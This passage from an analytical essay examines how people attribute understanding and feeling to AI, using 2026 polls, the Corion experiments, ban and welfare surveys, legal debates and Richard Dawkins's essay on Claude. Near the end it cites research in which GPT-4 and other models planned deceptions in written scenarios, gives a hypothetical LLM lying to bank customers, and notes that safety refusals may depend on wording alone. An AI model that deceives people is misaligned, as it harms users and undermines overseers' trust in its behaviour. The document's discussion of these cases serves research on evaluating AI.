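Autonomy had a more consistent effect, but it isn't clear that people were reacting to Corion's mind. An assistant that can turn itself on at any time is harder to control, whether or not it has a mind. To separate the effect of perceived mind from that of controllability, researchers could describe an AI that has its own goals but that people can easily switch off.

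The effect was also small. Autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and, going by the published statistics, by only about 0.1 in the last and largest. In the last experiment, 114 of the people who read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient failed the attention check, compared with 9 to 22 in each of the other groups, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The finding doesn't depend on that experiment, because the first and third had no such imbalance.

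Autonomy made people more worried, but these experiments had little chance of detecting a change in the policies they want, so they don't show that policy views stayed the same. In the first experiment, perceived harm correlated with support for bans at 0.51. If perceived harm fully explained that support, a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in harm would raise support by about 0.14 (0.28 × 0.51). The observed rise was close to that, at 0.12, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.14 would take about 1,600 participants, and the experiment had only 254.

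The ban questions were also only loosely related to the description of Corion. Someone alarmed by Corion has no obvious reason to want a ban on AI-enhanced humans. Asking whether companies should be allowed to sell an assistant that can turn itself on would have been a more sensitive test.

None of the experiments varied understanding. Corion could do the same calculations and searches in every version, so the results don't show whether people would fear an AI more if they thought it understood what it was doing.

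### What the 2026 polls can't show

Most Americans polled in 2026 were worried about AI. In September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Politico poll that month, reported in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would lead to human extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but want to slow its development rather than stop it.

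A similar share worry about the pace of development. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In February, 63% had said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), compared with 49% in the 2023 AIMS supplement. Concern has probably grown since 2023, though the surveys worded the question differently.

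These figures depend on cut-offs, as those for ChatGPT's consciousness did. The standfirst of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the Politico result as about two thirds of respondents warning of "moderate risk". That figure includes the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 17% who thought extinction almost certain, so only about 26% chose "moderate".

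None of these questions covered what people think AI understands or feels, and people have many other reasons to worry. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he can worry about without thinking that a truck understands anything. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

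In the same poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% of all respondents had that concern without choosing agents as the greater worry, which is more than half of those concerned.

Adding a question about understanding would produce a correlation but would not explain it. Quinnipiac ran its poll after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, and such news could make people more afraid of AI and more likely to think it has a mind.

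Fear might also lead to attribution. In Hou and colleagues' experiment on the language of articles about AI, a separate group of 97 people read articles on its dangers and afterwards used more humanlike language to describe a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor is 2.7, below the 3 that Colombatto and colleagues required for a conclusive result.

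### Support for bans on AI

The AIMS surveys of 2023 asked about bans on developing several technologies. The last two questions appeared only in the supplement:

| Proposed ban | Support in main survey | Support in supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 68% | 72% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 66% | 71% |
| Sentience in AI | 62% | 70% |
| Data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | not asked | 64% |
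| General AI that is smarter than humans | not asked | 63% |

Support for bans hardly varied with the kind of mind involved. A ban on sentient AI was slightly less popular than one on AI-enhanced humans, who would already have human minds. People may be wary of all these technologies, or may tend to agree with any proposal in a survey.

Most supporters of a ban on sentient AI also can't have supported it because they thought current systems were sentient. In the main survey, 62% of people supported the ban, but only 19% thought that any existing AI was sentient.

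Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the supplement to study what predicts support for slowing down or banning AI. People who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government more were more supportive, while people who trusted AI companies and AI technology were less supportive. Their research questions were about risk and trust, so the results don't show whether people who attribute more mental capacities to AI want tighter rules.

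In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a ban on AI with subjective experience: 31% of the US public agreed that governments should ban it, and 41% disagreed. The format of the questions probably explains much of the gap, though opinion could also have changed in a year. The scale Dreksler and colleagues used had a midpoint for people who neither agreed nor disagreed. AIMS had no midpoint, only a "no opinion" option, so people with a weak preference had to choose a side. The AIMS questions also appeared in a survey largely about sentience and threats from AI.

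Other proposals were more popular. The table gives the share of each group that agreed with statements about AI with subjective experience:

| Statement | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 41% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience | 59% | 46% |
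| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 17% |

The statement about safeguards didn't specify the risks or who faced them, so some people may have wanted to protect humans from AI and others to protect AI from humans.

Comparing the two groups gives a rough test of whether policy views follow beliefs about AI minds. Their support for immediate regulation differed by 25 points, although their forecasts of when AI will have subjective experience were similar. Beliefs about AI minds therefore probably don't explain most of this gap. Researchers may favour less regulation because it would affect their own work, or because they have more confidence in the technology.

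The belief that subjective experience would make AI more dangerous is harder to reconcile with the Corion experiments, in which sentience had no consistent effect on perceived harm. Asking people to compare AI with and without subjective experience invites them to think of reasons why it might matter, such as resentment or a wish to survive. The experiments described Corion as enjoying a breeze, and a description of a sentient AI that hated its job might have produced a different result.

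### Support for protecting AI

Attributed feelings have a clearer effect on whether people want to protect AI. Anthis and colleagues asked about all AIs in one survey and about sentient AIs in another:

| Statement | All AIs | Sentient AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 61% | 76% |
| They deserve to be treated with respect | 56% | 71% |
| I support welfare standards for them | 43% | 58% |
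| I support granting them legal rights | 27% | 38% |

The comparison isn't a proper experiment, because the supplement that asked about all AIs also had more questions about risks to humans, which could have made people less sympathetic. But the Corion experiments, which assigned descriptions at random, support the same conclusion. Describing Corion as either sentient or autonomous generally made people show more moral concern for AI.

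This concern has limits. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, even for an AI they were confident had subjective experience, the public and AI researchers gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights, and computing rights such as access to energy. Support for protecting such an AI was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to that for protecting businesses. Strong majorities thought it should have responsibilities, including being accountable for its actions.

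The public's median answer was that they would need to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration, and the researchers' was 65%. Most people thought it far less likely that the AI of 2024 had subjective experience, so few of them would have thought it met this standard.

All of this concerns feelings, and people might respond differently to understanding. In Gray and colleagues' study, people linked a character's capacity for thought and planning with blame, and its capacity for feeling with protection from harm. If people judge AI the same way, thinking that an LLM understands medicine would make them more inclined to blame it for a fatal mistake, but no more inclined to protect it. Researchers could test this by describing an AI that understands medicine and feels nothing.

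### Where attributions enter legal arguments

Legal personhood doesn't have to depend on a capacity for experience, although arguments about personhood for AI often begin there. Many countries treat companies as legal persons without anyone thinking that companies feel pain. A legislature could likewise give AI systems a limited legal status for practical reasons while denying that they understand anything. It could also accept that they understand and still refuse them any status. Attributing understanding or experience to AI systems can be a reason to give them legal rights, but anyone who makes that argument still has to explain why the capacity matters and what right follows from it.

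One worry about liability is that blaming an AI excuses its makers. Anthis and colleagues cite scholars who argue that machines have no minds and that holding them responsible distracts from the people involved. Whether a study finds this effect can depend on how researchers ask about responsibility. Hou and colleagues had participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility, without ties, so the AI could move up only if another party moved down. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Separate ratings would let participants hold both the AI and the restaurant fully responsible.

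A court could also make the restaurant pay without deciding whether its chatbot understands what "open" means. Understanding might matter more in a dispute about advertising. If a company tells patients that its chatbot understands their illness, and they rely on it for that reason, they can reasonably expect the company to defend that claim.

The main argument about companion chatbots concerns the effects on users who attribute feelings to them. Anthis and colleagues warn that children and other vulnerable users may neglect the people around them, and that a company could raise its prices or cut off access once users are attached. Both harms are possible whether or not the chatbot understands anyone, so regulators could make rules on price rises or children's access without first settling whether it does.

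Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI corrects the mistake of thinking that one is talking to a human. But it may have little effect on what people think the AI understands, because they go on attributing minds to systems they know are artificial. Requiring the chatbot to say "I don't understand you" as well would write one side of a philosophical dispute into law.

Rules on humanlike design could target features that encourage people to attribute mental states to AI, such as claims to have feelings. Month-long conversations with a relationship-seeking AI raised belief in AI consciousness, but a more humanlike style had no clear effect on how intelligent a chatbot seemed. Restricting such features might therefore make people less likely to think AI has feelings without much changing their views of its abilities. Regulators can also directly restrict what AI systems do. The European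 Union's AI Act, as Bullock and colleagues note, bans manipulative AI, and a chatbot can manipulate people whatever one thinks about its mind.

Companies also disagree about AI minds. Dreksler and colleagues report that at least one leading AI company has begun assessing possible AI welfare concerns, while Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has called research on the subject "premature, and frankly dangerous".

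### Richard Dawkins and Claude

On 2 May 2026, the British magazine UnHerd published *When Dawkins met Claude* (Dawkins, 2026), an essay by the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins about his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He had spent three days talking to it and shown it his unpublished novel. As quoted in *AI and the false consciousness trap* (Varoufakis, 2026), Dawkins found "a level of understanding so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that he told Claude it was conscious, even if it didn't know it.

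Dawkins went in one sentence from attributing understanding to Claude to attributing consciousness, which is a different claim. Claude's comments on the novel are fairly good evidence of understanding on an ability-based account, at least if it could comment equally well on other novels. They are evidence of consciousness only if we add a premise, such as that nothing could respond to fiction so well without having experiences.

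*Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, reconstructs Dawkins's argument. He holds that passing a sufficiently rich interrogation, in the spirit of Alan Turing's test, should count against denying that a system is conscious. He says Claude passes such an interrogation, and asks what more it could take if Claude still isn't conscious. Someone who thinks behaviour is only indirect evidence can accept that Claude passes and still answer the question, for instance by asking for evidence about what happens inside the system.

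The philosophers Koplin and Moss (2026), in *Is AI Conscious? One Famous Scientist Says It Could Be*, reply that the impression of a conscious mind comes from design. Developers take an LLM that continues any text and train it to play a helpful assistant, though they could have trained it to play a squirrel. This is a good reason not to take Claude's remarks about its own inner life at face value. It is a weaker argument against attributing understanding to the LLM, because playing an assistant doesn't explain how it could say anything perceptive about a novel it had never seen.

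The replies also disagree about what Dawkins believes. Koplin and Moss write that he didn't express certainty. Olson (2026), in *AI’s Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings*, says that he came to believe Claude was conscious, and Brown (2026), in *Dawkins convinced by the ghosts in the machine*, describes him as convinced. Dawkins wrote that when he suspects Claude isn't conscious, he doesn't tell it for fear of hurting its feelings. That could be a sincere concern, a joke or a habit of politeness. Professional readers can't agree on what Dawkins meant in a whole essay, so researchers won't learn much about what a survey participant meant from a single rating.

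Varoufakis thinks Dawkins went too far but calls the statement momentous. He points out that Dawkins has long used humanlike language for things without minds, as in *The Selfish Gene*. Brown recalls Daniel Dennett predicting in 2004 that people would eventually say computers are obviously conscious because "they're good company", and that this would settle the question. Surveys can test whether people come to say this. If they do, it would show that the public had stopped arguing, but it wouldn't show that the computers were conscious.

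Nobody measured whether the essay changed anyone's views. A researcher could randomly assign people to read the essay alone, the essay with a reply, or an essay of similar length on another subject. Participants would then separately rate Claude's understanding of fiction, its consciousness and its danger to people. If the essay raised all three ratings, readers would be inferring consciousness from understanding, as Dawkins did, and then inferring danger as well, which he did not.

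### Do attributions distort the debate?

Critics of anthropomorphism think that attributing understanding to AI exaggerates what it can do and hides the companies behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the risks, including misplaced trust in what AI understands and knows, confusion about who is responsible, and damage to public debate and governance. It links these risks to "unsupported" interpretations, so the criticism applies only when the attribution goes beyond the evidence. People with different accounts of understanding will disagree about when that is.

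Hou and colleagues tested part of the complaint. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", while another referred only to the mechanisms behind them. Across articles on LLMs and on recommendation systems, the evidence suggested that such wording had little or no effect on whom people held responsible, whether they feared losing control of AI, or how much they trusted safety testing.

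The results for LLMs alone were less clear. They favoured no effect on how responsible people held the developer, but were inconclusive on the AI's own responsibility and on loss of control. Participants read for less than an hour, while the critics are worried about years of headlines. The wording may also not have changed what participants attributed to AI, which the study could not show because it asked about AI's effects and not its mind. The articles' content mattered more than their wording. People who read about AI's dangers saw its effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing.

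The opposite worry is that denying that AI understands hides what it can do. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that LLMs map words onto meanings in roughly the way that matters in human brains, and so have some elements of understanding, whether or not they have experiences. If this is right, calling them "fancy auto-complete" gives people a poor idea of what to expect from them. Anthis and colleagues warn that people who attribute too little agency to AI may fail to take precautions against it.

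Keller and Eisenmann describe research in which GPT-4 and other large models used deceptive strategies in written scenarios, such as one in which a burglar asks where to find something valuable. To plan a deception, a person has to grasp that someone else can hold a false belief. Anyone who is sure that an LLM can't grasp this may conclude that it can't deceive, and so not check whether it does.

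This worry has even less experimental support than the critics' worry, because researchers haven't tested whether people who deny that AI understands are more complacent. Many may deny it and still be very worried, since someone who thinks that an LLM is a mindless text predictor has a strong reason to keep it away from hospital prescriptions.

Both sides could test their claims by measuring how accurately people predict an LLM's behavior instead of how concerned they are. Researchers could show people a named LLM, ask how well it understands other people's beliefs, and then ask how often it would deceive someone in each of 20 scenarios. They would then run the same scenarios on the LLM and compare the results with the predictions. It would support the critics if people who attributed more understanding overestimated the deception, and their opponents if people who attributed less underestimated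 it. Both could happen in the same study, since the two claims concern different people.

### Arguing from behaviour

We can often judge how dangerous an AI system is without deciding whether it understands anything. If an LLM lies to customers in 5% of realistic tests, a bank that uses it to answer calls should expect lies, and the customers' losses will be the same whichever account of understanding is correct. We can often judge the danger without deciding whether the system is conscious, too. Häggström, in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, considers that question important for a different reason, which is that we might accidentally create sentient AIs and cause them enormous suffering.

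Arguing from behaviour also makes disagreements easier to resolve. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could run the bank's tests together and agree on the 5%, although they would still disagree about whether the LLM understands money.

But tests cover only some situations, and people have to judge the rest. Keller and Eisenmann describe a standard test of whether someone can track another person's false belief, in which a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original version, but often failed when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. Someone who had seen only the first result would have overestimated the model. A later study found that many such errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag, so judging the model by its failures alone might have led people to expect too little of it.

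The same problem affects tests of safety. An LLM that refuses to help with poisons in a thousand tests might refuse whenever a request is dangerous, or only when it contains certain words. The test results would look the same in either case until someone phrased a request differently. To tell the two apart, testers need more varied requests or evidence about the LLM's internal workings. People with ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding ask for the same evidence when judging whether an LLM understands. A safety report can describe that evidence and which new requests the LLM is likely to refuse, and readers can use it even if they disagree about what "understand" means.
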